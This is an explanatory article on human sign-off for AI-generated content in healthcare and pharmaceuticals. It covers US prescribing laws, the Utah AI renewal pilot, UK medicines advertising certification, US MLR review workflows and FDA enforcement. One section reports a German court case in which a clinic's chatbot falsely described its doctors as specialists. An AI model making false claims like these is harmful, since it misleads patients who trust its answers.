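# Human Sign-off on AI Output in Pharma and Healthcare

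## What sign-off is and why these sectors require it

Human sign-off is the recorded act by which an accountable person lets a document or decision take effect. Medicine and the drug industry relied on it long before either used artificial intelligence (AI). Doctors sign prescriptions, for example, and quality staff at drug factories release or reject each batch. Software can now do much of the work before the signature, but rules in both sectors mostly leave the signature to a person.

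A drug company can have a language model write an advertisement for an asthma medicine in an afternoon, but in the UK the industry's code of practice requires a named doctor or pharmacist to certify the final text before it is released. Renewing an asthma prescription in the United States usually requires a similar approval, because state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, as KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* explains. Software can pull up the patient's history and fill in the order, but the pharmacy cannot dispense the medicine until a prescriber approves the order. A pilot in Utah, which began in January 2026, aims to remove this approval step for some drugs.

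At both stops, AI may prepare, check and recommend, but someone outside the system who answers for the output must approve it before it takes effect. Reading an advertisement after it has reached doctors is too late to count as sign-off. A second AI model cannot give the approval, however well it checks, and neither can a clerk who clicks a button but bears no consequences.

Professional and industry bodies tend to put the idea more loosely. The International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations (IFPMA), the drug industry's global trade body, says in its *Artificial intelligence (“AI”) ethics principles* (2022) that companies should not give AI "complete autonomy" in decisions that could directly and significantly affect individuals. A company could arguably meet that wording by checking a sample of decisions afterwards. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest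 US doctors' organization, says it adopted policies in June 2026 that treat AI as an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker, in both clinical decision support and insurers' coverage decisions.

Neither text is law, but state legislatures have been passing laws on AI. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) cites the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, which counted 115 AI measures passed by legislatures in 30 states during 2026, with human oversight in health care among the most common subjects. Eight states limited insurers' ability to deny or reduce coverage based on AI alone. At least five restricted AI in mental health care, generally by allowing only licensed humans to provide therapy. Starting in January 2027, California will require health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgment when they use clinical AI.

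### Four meanings of "human oversight"

Laws and company policies use the phrase "human oversight" for at least four arrangements:

- approval before effect, in which a person reviews each output and nothing happens until that person approves it (often called human-in-the-loop, and the only one of the four that is sign-off on the output itself);
- power to intervene during operation, in which the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as a nurse can stop an automated infusion pump;
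- retrospective review, in which the system acts and a person later checks its decisions, either all of them or a sample;
- approval of the product, in which a regulator or an institution assesses the system before use and nobody has to review individual outputs.

Forms of sign-off differ in which patients an error can harm before anyone notices it. With approval before effect, a bad output reaches a patient only if the reviewer misses it too. A power to intervene protects the patient only if the person watching notices in time, which is plausible for a nurse watching one pump but much less so for a supervisor watching a thousand simultaneous chats. Retrospective review comes too late for the first patients an error affects, though it can protect later ones. The protection from product approval depends on whether testing covered the kinds of patients who later turn up and whether the software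 stays close to the version the assessors saw.

An operator can keep describing a system as supervised even after the way people review its output changes. Legal Reader's *Utah Pilot Lets AI Renew Prescriptions* describes a plan in which a doctor reviews the first group of renewals for each type of medication, and doctors then check only a random portion. The statement "doctors review the AI's renewals" would be true in both phases.

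The arrangements also come from different authorities. In the United States, the federal government traditionally regulates medical technology and the states oversee medical professionals, as KSL notes. Classing an AI prescriber as a device therefore points towards product approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while classing it as medical practice points towards state rules on who may act.

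### Five reasons, and whether they depend on AI being worse than people

The five reasons for sign-off have separate origins in law and institutional habit. Most of them do not depend on AI being less accurate than people. Any reason that does depend on this weakens as models improve.

**Professional licensing.** The law allows only people who have met the state's conditions for a licence to prescribe. An unlicensed pharmacology student may not prescribe, even if they know more about drugs than a licensed doctor. Accuracy alone does not confer permission, so the rule applies to AI even if it performs as well as a doctor. The case for keeping the rule still depends partly on AI being worse, because the required training and examinations exist to secure competence. A legislature that believed software had shown the same competence could extend the permission to it.

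KSL reports that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told KSL that Utah had in effect already given a medical licence to something that is not human. He does not oppose AI prescribing, but he wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

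In October 2026, the AMA published a framework for "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out clinical functions themselves. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* summarizes its central idea, that AI earns clinical authority through evidence and keeps it through demonstrated performance. A month later, AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* announced a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. The two positions can be reconciled if a system can be authorized to perform a task without holding a licence, so that it does defined work while a person or institution remains responsible for it. That would still be a considerable change from a doctor approving every output.

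These sectors also require sign-off so that someone other than the author approves the work. Authors tend to see what they meant to write, and they may have a deadline or a sales target. This reason comes more from quality control than from medicine. Under US good manufacturing practice, the binding quality rules for making medicines, a drug manufacturer must have a quality unit with the power to approve or reject procedures, specifications and batches. The UK advertising code likewise bars the person who drew up the material from certifying it.

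The rule applies to careful and careless authors alike, so it covers AI even if AI is no worse than people, as long as it sometimes errs. But the rule alone requires only a second reader, who need not be human. Two models trained on similar data may share blind spots, which is a good reason not to let one approve the other's work. A checker with different enough weaknesses could in principle address that concern, so the requirement for a human has to rest on the other reasons.

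A signature identifies someone whom a court can order to pay damages or a licensing board can bar from practice. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, asked who would be liable for problems arising from a refill in the state's AI prescription pilot (remark to *The Wall Street Journal*, cited in Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment*, 2026). Even if the software made fewer mistakes than doctors, the patients it injured would still need someone to hold accountable.

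Someone other than the signatory can be held accountable for AI output. IFPMA's principles hold the company accountable, including for AI it buys from others. Doctronic, the company behind Utah's pilot, carries insurance for the software's errors, according to Legal Reader. *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024), the World Health Organization's guidance on large multimodal models (AI systems that can take in several kinds of data, such as text and images), includes recommendations on liability and calls for mechanisms to compensate patients, according to Gavi, the vaccine alliance. Patients can therefore be compensated without a signatory. Professional discipline is harder to replace, because an insurer holds no professional licence that a licensing board could withdraw.

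Doctors' organizations are trying to limit the liability that doctors take on when they sign. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the AMA's liability framework of October 2026 splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. It also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, contract terms that settle in advance who pays for a claim. On 9 November the AMA's delegates went further and voted to seek laws that protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or to follow its recommendation, and that place liability for defective clinical AI products on the vendor, manufacturer or distributor, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The protection for physicians matters particularly for sign-off, because a doctor who fears a lawsuit for overruling the tool is not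 really free to refuse approval.

Inspectors of drug factories and advertising often arrive months after the event. A signed record shows them who approved which version and when, and gives them a person to question. This is useful however accurate the AI is. Software logs can hold far more than a signature does, including the inputs, the model version and every later edit, but they don't contain anyone's statement that they judged the result fit for use.

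Regulators have not yet settled how much of that detail inspectors should see. IFPMA's *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026) describes the choice between having a company keep information available for routine inspections and requiring it to submit the information in the regulatory dossier, the file that supports a medicine's authorization. The choice matters most for medicines already on the market, because companies keep changing the process after approval.

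These sectors require sign-off partly because some errors cause harm that nobody can undo. This reason stems from the risk-based approach that regulators take to safety generally. The FDA's published principles for AI in drug development call for oversight in proportion to the context of use and the model's risk. Smith gives the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer since the last visit. An audit the following month might find the mistaken prescription renewal, but by then the patient may have bled.

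This reason does depend on accuracy. Reviewing AI output before it takes effect improves safety only if the AI and its reviewer together do less harm than the AI alone, and some authors expect that to stop being true. A viewpoint in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026, quoted in TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, argued that in cognitive medical work AI alone is likely to give better care than doctors alone or doctors working with AI. Its authors expect the gap to widen as models improve and as reliance on them erodes doctors' skills. They include the chief executive of a health AI company and a venture capitalist as well as medical ethics researchers. Their claim is a forecast, though trials can check it.

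### The objection that a signature adds delay and blame but no safety

Requiring sign-off can delay treatment. In MS NOW's *Letting AI process refills is the wrong solution to a pressing problem*, an emergency physician describes a woman in her sixties who had run out of blood pressure tablets days earlier and couldn't get anyone to approve more over the phone. She waited four hours in an emergency room for a drug she had taken successfully for five years. The physician opposes AI refills, which makes this example of the burden of waiting for approval more telling.

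The doubt about safety rests mainly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The WHO guidance, as summarized in Medical Laboratory Observer's *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models*, covers two forms: professionals or patients overlook errors they would otherwise have caught, or they hand the model a difficult choice they should have made themselves. A reviewer can sign off in either case, and the record will look the same as if they had thought hard. Trials in diagnosis have measured automation bias. Better models may well make it worse, since a reviewer who has just approved five hundred sound drafts has some reason to skim the next one.

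To test the objection, researchers would need to run the same cases through the AI alone and through the AI with an approver, at a normal workload and with known errors planted among the outputs. They would count the errors the approver caught, the correct outputs the approver made worse, and the harm patients suffered while waiting for approval. Measuring how often an AI agrees with doctors cannot replace this test. Reason cites a study in which Doctronic's treatment plans aligned with clinicians' in 99.2% of cases, but that figure does not show who was right in the other cases or whether a reviewer would have noticed an error.

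An invented example shows how sign-off can go from helping to harming as an AI improves. An AI handles 10,000 renewals and gets 1% wrong, and the approver catches 60 of the 100 errors. If the approver also wrongly alters 0.5% of the 9,900 correct renewals, that adds about 50 new errors, so sign-off prevents roughly 10 errors overall, not counting the harm from delay. If the AI's error rate halves and the approver performs as before, the approver catches 30 errors but still adds about 50, which makes sign-off a net harm. Sign-off would again be a net benefit if approvers rarely spoiled correct outputs, or if the errors they caught were much more serious than the ones they introduced, so a trial has to measure the severity of mistakes as well as their number.

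Testing the complaint about blame requires malpractice claims and licensing board cases, which would show whether the people penalized had the time, information and practical freedom to refuse to sign. If most of them did not, their signatures let the public punish someone but did not serve as a check for patients.

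## UK medicines advertising: certification by a doctor or pharmacist

Drug companies in the UK may not issue promotional material for a prescription medicine until a doctor or pharmacist has certified it. The rule comes from a code of practice that the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), the industry's trade body, first agreed in 1958. Clause 8 of the current edition, ABPI (2024), sets out who may certify material, what they must examine and which records the company must keep.

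The Code deals mainly with promotion to health professionals, because companies may not advertise prescription-only medicines to the public, except in vaccination and other campaigns that health ministers have approved. Clause 8 also requires certification of some non-promotional material, such as leaflets explaining a disease to patients.

### What Clause 8 requires

One person certifies the material on the company's behalf. This signatory must be a registered doctor or a UK-registered pharmacist, or a UK-registered dentist if the product is only for dental use. Under the notes to the clause, companies should also consider a candidate's product knowledge, experience, length of service and seniority, and signatories must have a detailed, up-to-date knowledge of the Code.

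The company must give its signatories' names and qualifications in advance to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the government regulator, and to the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA), which administers the Code. It must also report changes promptly. If someone later questions an advertisement, both bodies can check whether the signer was nominated at the time. An AI system has no professional registration, so a company cannot nominate one.

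The signatory must not be the person responsible for developing or drawing up the material. A marketing manager who has spent a month working with a trial report knows which patients took part, and may not notice that the advertisement leaves that information out.

AI makes it harder to identify the author. If the marketing manager prompts a language model and edits the result, the manager has drawn up the material and the signatory can certify it. If the signatory writes the prompt and picks the best of four drafts, the signatory has arguably done the author's job, even without typing any of the text. Clause 8 doesn't specify how much help with the wording makes a signatory an author. It is safer for signatories to send back comments and leave the rewriting, with or without AI, to someone else.

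Material must be in its "final form, to which no subsequent amendments will be made" when the signatory certifies it. A final proof meets this requirement. For a printed item, the signatory can certify the final electronic version, but the company may not use the printed copies until someone has examined one and signed to confirm that it matches. A proofreader can do this check. For audio, video and interactive systems, the company must either have a written transcript available or certify an electronic copy that nobody can alter.

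By signing the certificate, the signatory confirms having examined the final form and believing that it:

- complies with the regulations on advertising and with the Code;
- is not inconsistent with the medicine's marketing authorisation (its licence) or its summary of product characteristics, the official description of its uses, doses and risks;
- presents the facts about the medicine fairly and truthfully.

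The signatory certifies a belief, which can be honest but mistaken. They also certify that they have examined the material, so someone who had read only an AI summary of a brochure could not truthfully sign. Matching each claim to a reference is not enough to show that a brochure is fair, because every sentence can be accurate while the layout puts the benefits in the headline and the main risk on the last page.

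If the material stays in use, the company must have it recertified at least every two years, because the evidence or the official description of the medicine may have changed even if the text has not. PMCPA's *Types of content*, part of its February 2026 social media guidance, applies this rule to old posts, so a company should recertify a disease-awareness post within two years or take it down.

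For at least three years after the material's last use, the company must keep the certificate, the material in the form certified, and a record of who received the material, how it was sent and when it first went out. The MHRA can ask for details of the advertisement, though not the certificate, without any time limit.

### The PMCPA's answer on AI

PMCPA (2025), guidance last revised in June 2025, does not forbid companies from using AI to help review promotional material. The PMCPA expects companies to have policies, training and a risk assessment suited to their use of AI, and points them to IFPMA's AI toolkit. Companies that use AI still keep all their responsibilities. The PMCPA gives certification under Clause 8.1 as an example of a requirement that they cannot fulfil "solely by the use of AI".

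Clause 8 requires the signatory to examine the final form of the advertisement personally. A company therefore has little basis for reading "solely" as allowing AI to do most of the certifying, with a doctor adding a signature at the end. AI can help the signatory by finding the page of a trial report that supports a claim, or by flagging a missing warning.

If AI is relevant to a complaint, the PMCPA's adjudicators may consider the company's processes and governance for AI. The guidance doesn't specify whether good governance would help a company or only poor governance would count against it. A company would be wise to record which tool it used and what its staff checked, since the certificate would not show this. The guidance covers AI that reviews material but not AI that writes to doctors directly.

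### One email, and one changed word

In this invented example, a company wants to email GPs about an inhaler for adults with asthma. A marketing manager gives a language model the trial report and asks for a 150-word email. The draft's main claim is that the inhaler reduced the risk of a serious asthma attack by 30%.

The Code doesn't allow companies to give a relative risk without the absolute risk. In the trial, 20% of patients on the comparison treatment had a serious attack, against 14% of those on the inhaler, so the manager adds both figures. The manager also deletes "safe", which the Code bans unless the company qualifies it, and adds the prescribing information and the statement on reporting side effects. The company needs the GPs' permission before sending them promotional email.

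After the company's internal review, a designer builds the email with its subject line, images and links. The signatory examines this version and certifies it with a validated electronic signature. The company files the certificate with a copy of the email. After sending the email, it adds a record of who received it and when.

Suppose that, after approval but before sending, the manager asks the model to make the text livelier. The model changes "the inhaler reduced serious attacks" to "the inhaler prevented serious attacks", which overstates the result because 14% of patients on the inhaler still had a serious attack. Even a harmless correction would need a new certificate, because Clause 8 contains no exception for small changes.

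The signatory must therefore examine the amended email and certify it again. Software that highlights the changes can speed this up, but the new certificate covers the whole email. The signatory has to consider, for example, whether "prevented" changes how a GP will read the figures in the next paragraph. The company must file the new version with the new certificate. Clause 8 doesn't require the company to repeat the whole internal review, though its own procedures may.

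Recertifying is a modest burden for a team that writes a few emails a month. But a model can produce fifty versions in minutes, and a signatory must review each one the company wants to use. Faster drafting may therefore do little to speed up a campaign, and it gives the company a reason to press signatories to read faster.

### Who enforces the Code and what a breach costs

If the company sent the amended email without a new certificate, a GP who received it could complain to the PMCPA. The PMCPA is a division of the ABPI but operates independently of it. ABPI members must follow the Code as a condition of membership, and more than sixty other companies have agreed to do so. If a company refuses to accept the PMCPA's jurisdiction, the complaint goes to the MHRA. *Advertising investigations* (2026) contains the MHRA's decisions on advertisements reported to have broken the law.

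PMCPA's *Annual Report 2025* describes the complaints procedure. A case preparation manager decides whether a complaint should proceed. At least two members of the Code of Practice Panel then rule on the evidence from both sides, and the complainant must prove the case on the balance of probabilities. Either side can appeal to a board with more independent members than industry members. Complaints received in 2024 took an average of 52 weeks to complete, so a campaign may be over long before the ruling. According to its *Publications*, the PMCPA has since been consulting on changes to its constitution and procedure.

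A company in breach must undertake to stop using the material and to take all possible steps to avoid a similar breach. It also pays an administrative charge for each separate allegation it loses. In 2025 the charge was £5,000 for ABPI members and £6,000 for other companies, rising to £13,000 and £14,000 after an unsuccessful appeal. The PMCPA describes these charges as a contribution to the cost of handling complaints, not as fines.

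Such sums are small for a large drug company, and publicity may matter more. The PMCPA publishes a report on every completed case. If a company breaches Clause 2, which covers conduct that discredits the industry, the PMCPA also advertises the case in the medical, pharmaceutical and nursing press, and the company pays £4,000 towards the cost. The Appeal Board can order an audit, a corrective statement or a public reprimand, and the ABPI can expel a member. The Appeal Board seldom uses these powers. Complaints received in 2024 had led to two reprimands and two audits by May 2026.

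PMCPA's *Clause 8* lists a recent case against Allergan, in which the PMCPA received the complaint on 27 February 2026 and completed the case on 5 October. Clause 8.1 appears under both "breach" and "no breach", so the Panel must have ruled on certification at least twice, with different results. The same is true of Clause 11.1, part of the rules on marketing authorisations. The Panel also found a breach of Clause 5.1, on high standards, but not of Clause 2. At the 2025 rates, Allergan would owe at least £5,000, and more if the breaches arose from several allegations. The PMCPA's list of rulings gives clauses and dates but not the facts, so it does not show what material was uncertified or wrongly certified.

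The PMCPA does not appear to have published a ruling on AI-generated material so far. Such a ruling could be hard to find, because the PMCPA indexes cases by clause and the Code has no separate clause on AI.

The same list provides a little evidence on how well certification works. Of the 12 most recent entries under Clause 8.1, nine include a breach of it, and in all nine the company also breached at least one other clause. Seven of the nine involve Clause 12, which covers prescribing information and other obligatory details. The clause numbers don't show whether the companies issued this material without proper certification or their signatories approved material with faults that a careful reader should notice.

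Complaint statistics also cannot show what share of errors signatories catch. The Panel found at least one breach in 58% of the cases it took up from complaints received in 2024, but people complain about material they already suspect. The figure leaves out drafts signatories rejected and faulty advertisements nobody reported. To measure the benefit of certification, companies would have to record what their signatories changed or refused and have someone independent check a sample of what the signatories approved.

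### Chatbots and messages with no final form

A signatory cannot examine a chatbot's answer in advance if the chatbot composes it while a doctor waits. The same problem arises when a model writes a new paragraph for each recipient of an email. Clause 8 applies to promotional material on "interactive data systems and the internet", so text is not exempt just because it appears only on a screen.

A company might argue instead that the chatbot's answers are not promotion, because the Code excludes replies to unsolicited enquiries from health professionals if the replies are accurate, stick to the question and are not promotional. The chatbot could then give an uncertified answer to a doctor who asks, unprompted, whether a tablet contains lactose. But an enquiry is unsolicited only if the company has not invited it. A button reading "Ask me about our new inhaler" looks like an invitation, and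 suggesting the next question at the end of each answer may look like one too. Even if the enquiry is unsolicited, one sentence praising the product could take the reply outside the exclusion.

For chatbots that do promote medicines, companies could try certifying templates, certifying every variant or certifying the limits of the system.

Certifying templates works if people have written all the parts in advance. The notes to Clause 8.1 state that, for dynamic content such as websites, "each possible combination does not need to be certified". Suppose an email has five possible openings, six clinical paragraphs, four images and five endings. These parts make 600 different emails, but the signatory can examine the 20 parts instead.

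The company still has to consider context, because two parts that are acceptable alone can mislead together. For example, a paragraph on good results in adults might follow an opening about asthma in children and suggest that the medicine works in both groups. The PMCPA's social media guidance raises a similar concern about staff comments, which may change the meaning of a certified post above them. AI could choose among certified parts under this approach, as long as the company had ruled out misleading pairings.

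The approach stops working when the template contains a gap for the model to fill in its own words. Under the note on dynamic content, signatories do not have to examine every arrangement of known material, but it would be hard to justify applying the note to a sentence that did not exist when they signed.

Certifying every variant fits the wording of the clause best. A company could have a model generate 2,000 answers to likely questions, have signatories certify them, and limit the chatbot to choosing from them. At five minutes per answer, certification would take about 167 hours, and within two years the company would have to recertify every answer still in use. A doctor with an unusual question would get either no answer or one that did not quite fit. Alternatively, the chatbot could write freely but hold each reply until a signatory certified it. That would also satisfy the clause, but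 a doctor who asked a question at night might have to wait until morning.

The third possibility is to certify the system itself: its instructions, the documents it may draw on, the topics it must refuse and its test results. The best textual support for this is the note that lets companies certify an interactive system from an electronic copy that nobody can change. A company could freeze the model and its instructions and argue that this is such a copy. But a frozen model can still give an answer that no one has seen, and the signatory must certify that the final form is a fair and truthful presentation of the facts. Good test results are evidence of how the chatbot will usually answer, but they don't replace examining the answer that a particular doctor receives.

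A better argument for certifying limits comes from how the Code treats sales representatives. A representative who visits a surgery improvises, and no signatory approves each sentence. The company certifies the briefing material, trains the representative, and answers for what the representative does. If that is acceptable for a person, a company could ask why a well-tested chatbot needs stricter treatment, especially as it would leave a complete record of every conversation.

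The comparison gives some support for changing the Code, but it doesn't fit the present text. Clause 8 treats promotional content on interactive systems as material to certify, whereas a representative's conversation is an activity. The risks also differ, because one badly briefed representative may mislead a few dozen doctors before a manager notices, while a fault in a chatbot can affect every doctor who uses it on the same day. Certifying a chatbot's limits would mean approving the product instead of its output. If the ABPI wanted to allow that, it would need to specify how much testing was enough, and probably require companies to check the conversations afterwards.

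Under the present wording, a promotional chatbot can give only answers that a signatory has certified, either in advance or before each one is sent. The PMCPA has not yet confirmed or rejected this interpretation in a published ruling.

### Who answers for a statement that nobody approved

A German court has considered who is responsible when a chatbot makes a false claim that nobody checked. The defendant, Aesthetify, offers cosmetic treatments and used a chatbot on its website to answer questions and book appointments. In April 2025 the chatbot described the company's two managing directors, both doctors, as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, although neither had completed specialist training. It also gave them specialist titles that do not exist in Germany.

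A consumer association sued Aesthetify, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the company. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims, with a penalty of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach.

Aesthetify had argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that its developer had given it only accurate information. The court regarded the chatbot as a technical tool under the company's control. It noted that, after the association complained, the company had the chatbot reprogrammed to answer questions about specialist status neutrally and added a filter to suppress the German word for a medical specialist. The court also rejected the argument that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and check their answers. In its view, many people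 trust a computer's answer because they expect machines to make fewer errors than humans. The court left open whether a company would be liable if a user had provoked the false answer with a leading question.

The ruling may be overturned. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists it as not final as of June 2026, and the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the legal questions were new. Other jurisdictions have moved in a similar direction. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the ruling with a 2024 Canadian decision and a California law that bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously.

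The Hamm court applied German unfair-competition law to claims about doctors' qualifications, so its ruling does not interpret Clause 8 or bind the PMCPA or UK courts. But the Code would probably lead to a similar result on responsibility, because it holds companies responsible for what their contractors do on their behalf, even when the contractors ignore instructions. A drug company therefore could not shift the blame to its chatbot's supplier.

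A company that apologized for a chatbot's false claim, corrected it and compensated anyone harmed would still have breached Clause 8.1, because it issued promotional material that no signatory had examined. Aesthetify's fix also shows the weakness of certifying a system by the limits placed on it. A filter can block the word "specialist" after a complaint, but a chatbot might make the same false claim by calling the doctors "fully qualified plastic surgeons".

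## Company review of promotional material: how AI fits into the workflow

US drug companies generally use MLR review, in which medical, legal and regulatory staff check promotional material before it is used. The medical reviewer considers whether the evidence supports the claims, and the lawyer looks for legal risks. The regulatory reviewer compares the piece with the drug's labeling, the FDA-approved text on its uses, doses and risks. Unlike companies in the UK, US companies do not need a doctor or pharmacist to certify their advertisements. Each company decides who takes part in the review and whose approval is final, so it can also decide how much of the work to give to AI.

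### What US law requires

The FDA's *21 CFR Part 202*, the federal regulation on prescription drug advertisements, sets detailed rules for their content. For example, an advertisement may not use a misleading headline or picture, or cite a reference that does not support the claim. But the regulation doesn't name any professional who must approve an advertisement. It requires the FDA's prior approval only when the company or the FDA has received little-publicized information that the drug may cause deaths or serious damage, the FDA has told the company to include that information in advertisements, and the company has failed to present an adequate plan for doing so.

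A company must normally file each piece of promotional material with the FDA on Form FDA 2253 when it first publishes or distributes the piece, along with a copy of the current labeling, according to the FDA's *Providing Regulatory Submissions in Electronic and Non-Electronic Format* (2022). The company is not asking for permission, so it does not have to wait for a reply. The FDA encourages companies to add a version that links claims to their sources, but doesn't require it.

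Some drugs and media are exceptions. Before the FDA grants a drug accelerated approval, a faster route to market with extra conditions, the company must generally submit the material it plans to use in the first 120 days of sales. After that period, it must submit new material at least 30 days before use. The FDA can also require companies to submit television advertisements 45 days before they air, as RAPS's *Promotion of FDA-Regulated Medical Products* explains.

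Any company may ask the FDA to comment on a draft advertisement. If the FDA finds no violation but later changes its mind, it must give the company reasonable time to correct the advertisement before taking action. However, waiting for comments can significantly delay a campaign, according to Mondaq's *Pharmaceutical Advertising 2022* (2022).

When an advertisement breaks the rules, the law treats the company's stock of the drug as misbranded, even if nothing is wrong with the medicine or its packaging. The company is responsible no matter how it reviewed the advertisement. Part 202 alone would not prevent a company from using an AI check as the last step before publication. Human sign-off on US promotional material therefore depends on company procedure, which the company can change at any time.

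### One advertisement from brief to withdrawal

Suppose the company with the asthma inhaler wants a one-page advertisement in a US medical journal. A marketing manager writes the brief, which sets out the audience, the main message and the approved use. AI can suggest messages, but the manager decides which to use. The audit trail, the system's record of who did what and when, starts with the brief and its author.

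The manager then gives a language model the trial report and the labeling and asks for a draft. If the trial enrolled only adults who had suffered a serious asthma attack in the previous year, the model might shorten this to "adults with asthma", which reads better but covers far more people. Abhi Basu, who founded a company that helps drug companies control their approved wording, calls this "semantic drift" in pharmaphorum's *Is AI the missing link in fixing MLR*. He argues that models paraphrase to make text read smoothly rather than to preserve its meaning, and that reviewers are more used to the ways human copywriters drift. The manager has to decide which claims to keep. To trace such errors later, the company needs the prompt, the model version and the original draft in its audit trail.

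Next, someone links each claim to its source. An AI agent, a program that can carry out a task in several steps, can search the trial report and propose a page and paragraph. A person should open the page and decide whether it supports the claim as worded. The record should contain the passage, the version of the document and the name of the person who confirmed the match. *From automation to oversight* (Holah, 2026) describes company reference libraries full of duplicates and outdated documents. Experienced staff can often work around these, but AI handles them less well. Holah runs a business at IQVIA that sells review services.

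Moderna has made the best-documented attempt to use AI in this process. According to Veeva's *7 Steps to Accelerating MLR*, Moderna was the first company to use AI agents in PromoMats, Veeva's software for managing promotional material. One agent, Quick Check Agent, scans a piece before MLR review against editorial, brand, market, channel and compliance guidelines. It can flag spelling mistakes and overstated claims of efficacy. Veeva says the reviewer chooses which suggestions to apply and keeps final accountability. For the inhaler advertisement, the audit trail should include the flags that staff dismissed and their reasons. Otherwise, an investigator could not tell whether the AI missed a fault or a person dismissed its flag.

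The advertisement then goes to the three reviewers. The medical reviewer might ask for the absolute figures beside the 30% reduction in risk, and the regulatory reviewer might want the side effects in larger type. Moderna's reviewers can use a second tool, Content Agent, to summarize a document, answer questions about its text and images, or suggest alternative wording. Reviewers still have to read the whole page to judge whether it is fair. The audit trail shows each comment, who made it and which version they had open.

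During revision, AI can apply the comments and highlight the changes. The manager has to resolve conflicts, for instance when there is no room for both the extra figures and the larger type that reviewers requested. The record should connect each comment with the resulting change or the reason for rejecting it. The company's approvers then sign the final version electronically. Software can confirm that no comments remain open and that nobody has altered the file, but the approvers decide whether to publish. The audit trail links their names to the version they signed.

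Cohen (2026) explains in the Veeva blog post *Agentic AI for MLR* that documents become available in Veeva's own software for sales teams as soon as they are approved. Moderna chose a competitor's product for customer engagement in April 2026, according to Salesforce (2026). A company that uses two suppliers needs to ensure that its audit trail follows material from one system to the other, or it may not know which version doctors received.

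AI can also fill in Form FDA 2253 and attach the current labeling. An employee should confirm that the filed copy matches the published one and that the company files it on time. The audit trail includes the filing and its date.

The UK Code requires companies to approve material again every two years, but Part 202 does not. However, an advertisement becomes misleading if newer, more credible evidence has overturned its favourable claims, so the company needs to set its own expiry date and have a way to withdraw material early. If the inhaler's labeling gains a new warning, AI can find every piece that needs the warning, and staff can decide whether to revise or withdraw each one. In electronic filings, companies mark revised material "Replace" and withdrawn material "Delete" (FDA, 2019). The company's own record should also show when the old version, including copies held by sales representatives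 and agencies, went out of use.

Veeva's account of Moderna describes goals more than results. Moderna wanted a small MLR team to handle more material without hiring, and planned to measure reviewers' trust first and time savings and accuracy later. Its advertising agency reported early signs of better quality, but Veeva gives no figures for errors caught or hours saved. Jason Benagh, who runs Moderna's global marketing operations, goes further in pharmaphorum's *Accelerating the content lifecycle*, also supplied by Veeva, where he hopes for "an almost touch-free review process". Such a process would leave little of the human sign-off that Veeva describes elsewhere in the article.

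### What the FDA's enforcement campaign changes

On 9 September 2025, President Trump issued a memorandum on drug advertising to consumers, and the FDA announced a crackdown the same day. The FDA commissioner wrote to more than 1,500 holders of drug approvals, telling them to correct noncompliant advertising, according to AGG's *Talkin’ Bout a Revolution in Drug Advertising*. About 100 companies received enforcement letters. ProPharma's *FDA’s Crackdown on Drug Advertising* (2025) reports that the FDA had posted only five such letters earlier in the year.

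Letter totals for 2025 depend on which companies an author includes. In pharmaphorum, Basu reports more than 200 letters on drug advertising and promotion, 74 of them to drug and biologic manufacturers.

The campaign continued in 2026, mostly through untitled letters, which are less serious than warning letters but often precede formal action. The FDA's Office of Prescription Drug Promotion posted ten untitled letters and no warning letters in the second quarter, according to Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2026). RAPS's *FDA hands Arcutis an untitled letter for Good Morning America segment* reports a more recent letter, over a television interview in which the company's spokesperson, the gymnast Simone Biles, discussed a skin drug's benefits but not its risks. MLR staff can approve talking points for an interview but not the live answers, much as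 UK signatories cannot certify a chatbot's reply in advance.

The letters have not changed Part 202, but they have made it riskier for a company to rely on the FDA missing a fault. In 2025, the FDA announced that it would use AI to review drug advertisements. AGG's *Don't Stop Me Now* suggests that this may explain a quick run of letters in early 2026, though the FDA has not confirmed it. If AI lets the FDA examine more of the material it receives, a company can no longer assume that a minor email will go unread.

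Covington's summaries of the letters give a rough idea of which faults automated checks could catch. BioCorRx did not submit Form FDA 2253 when it first published a webpage for its opioid-withdrawal drug, an omission that software could easily flag. Amneal's brochure for a cancer drug claimed that "most side effects will resolve over time" and cited a general American Cancer Society article, which the FDA alleged did not support the claim for that drug. An AI that compared the claim with its source would have a good chance of detecting this.

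Other faults are harder to find by checking one claim at a time. Incyte's website for Niktimvo stated that 75% of people, 59 out of 79, had responded to treatment. The numbers were right, and the page defined complete and partial responses. But all 59 responses were partial, and the FDA alleged that the page overstated the drug's effect. BeOne's television advertisement for a leukaemia drug showed a woman crossing a narrow bridge and then smiling on a mountaintop, with the line "See your future clearly again." The FDA alleged that this suggested an improvement in patients' quality of life that BeOne had not demonstrated.

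A model that can process video might well flag the mountaintop, but only if the company asked it to assess the whole advertisement. A person would still have to decide how much optimism the trial data justified. AGG notes that the FDA judges the overall impression an advertisement makes on its intended audience, and that disclaimers often fail to correct that impression. The letters therefore give companies more reason to have a person review the whole piece.

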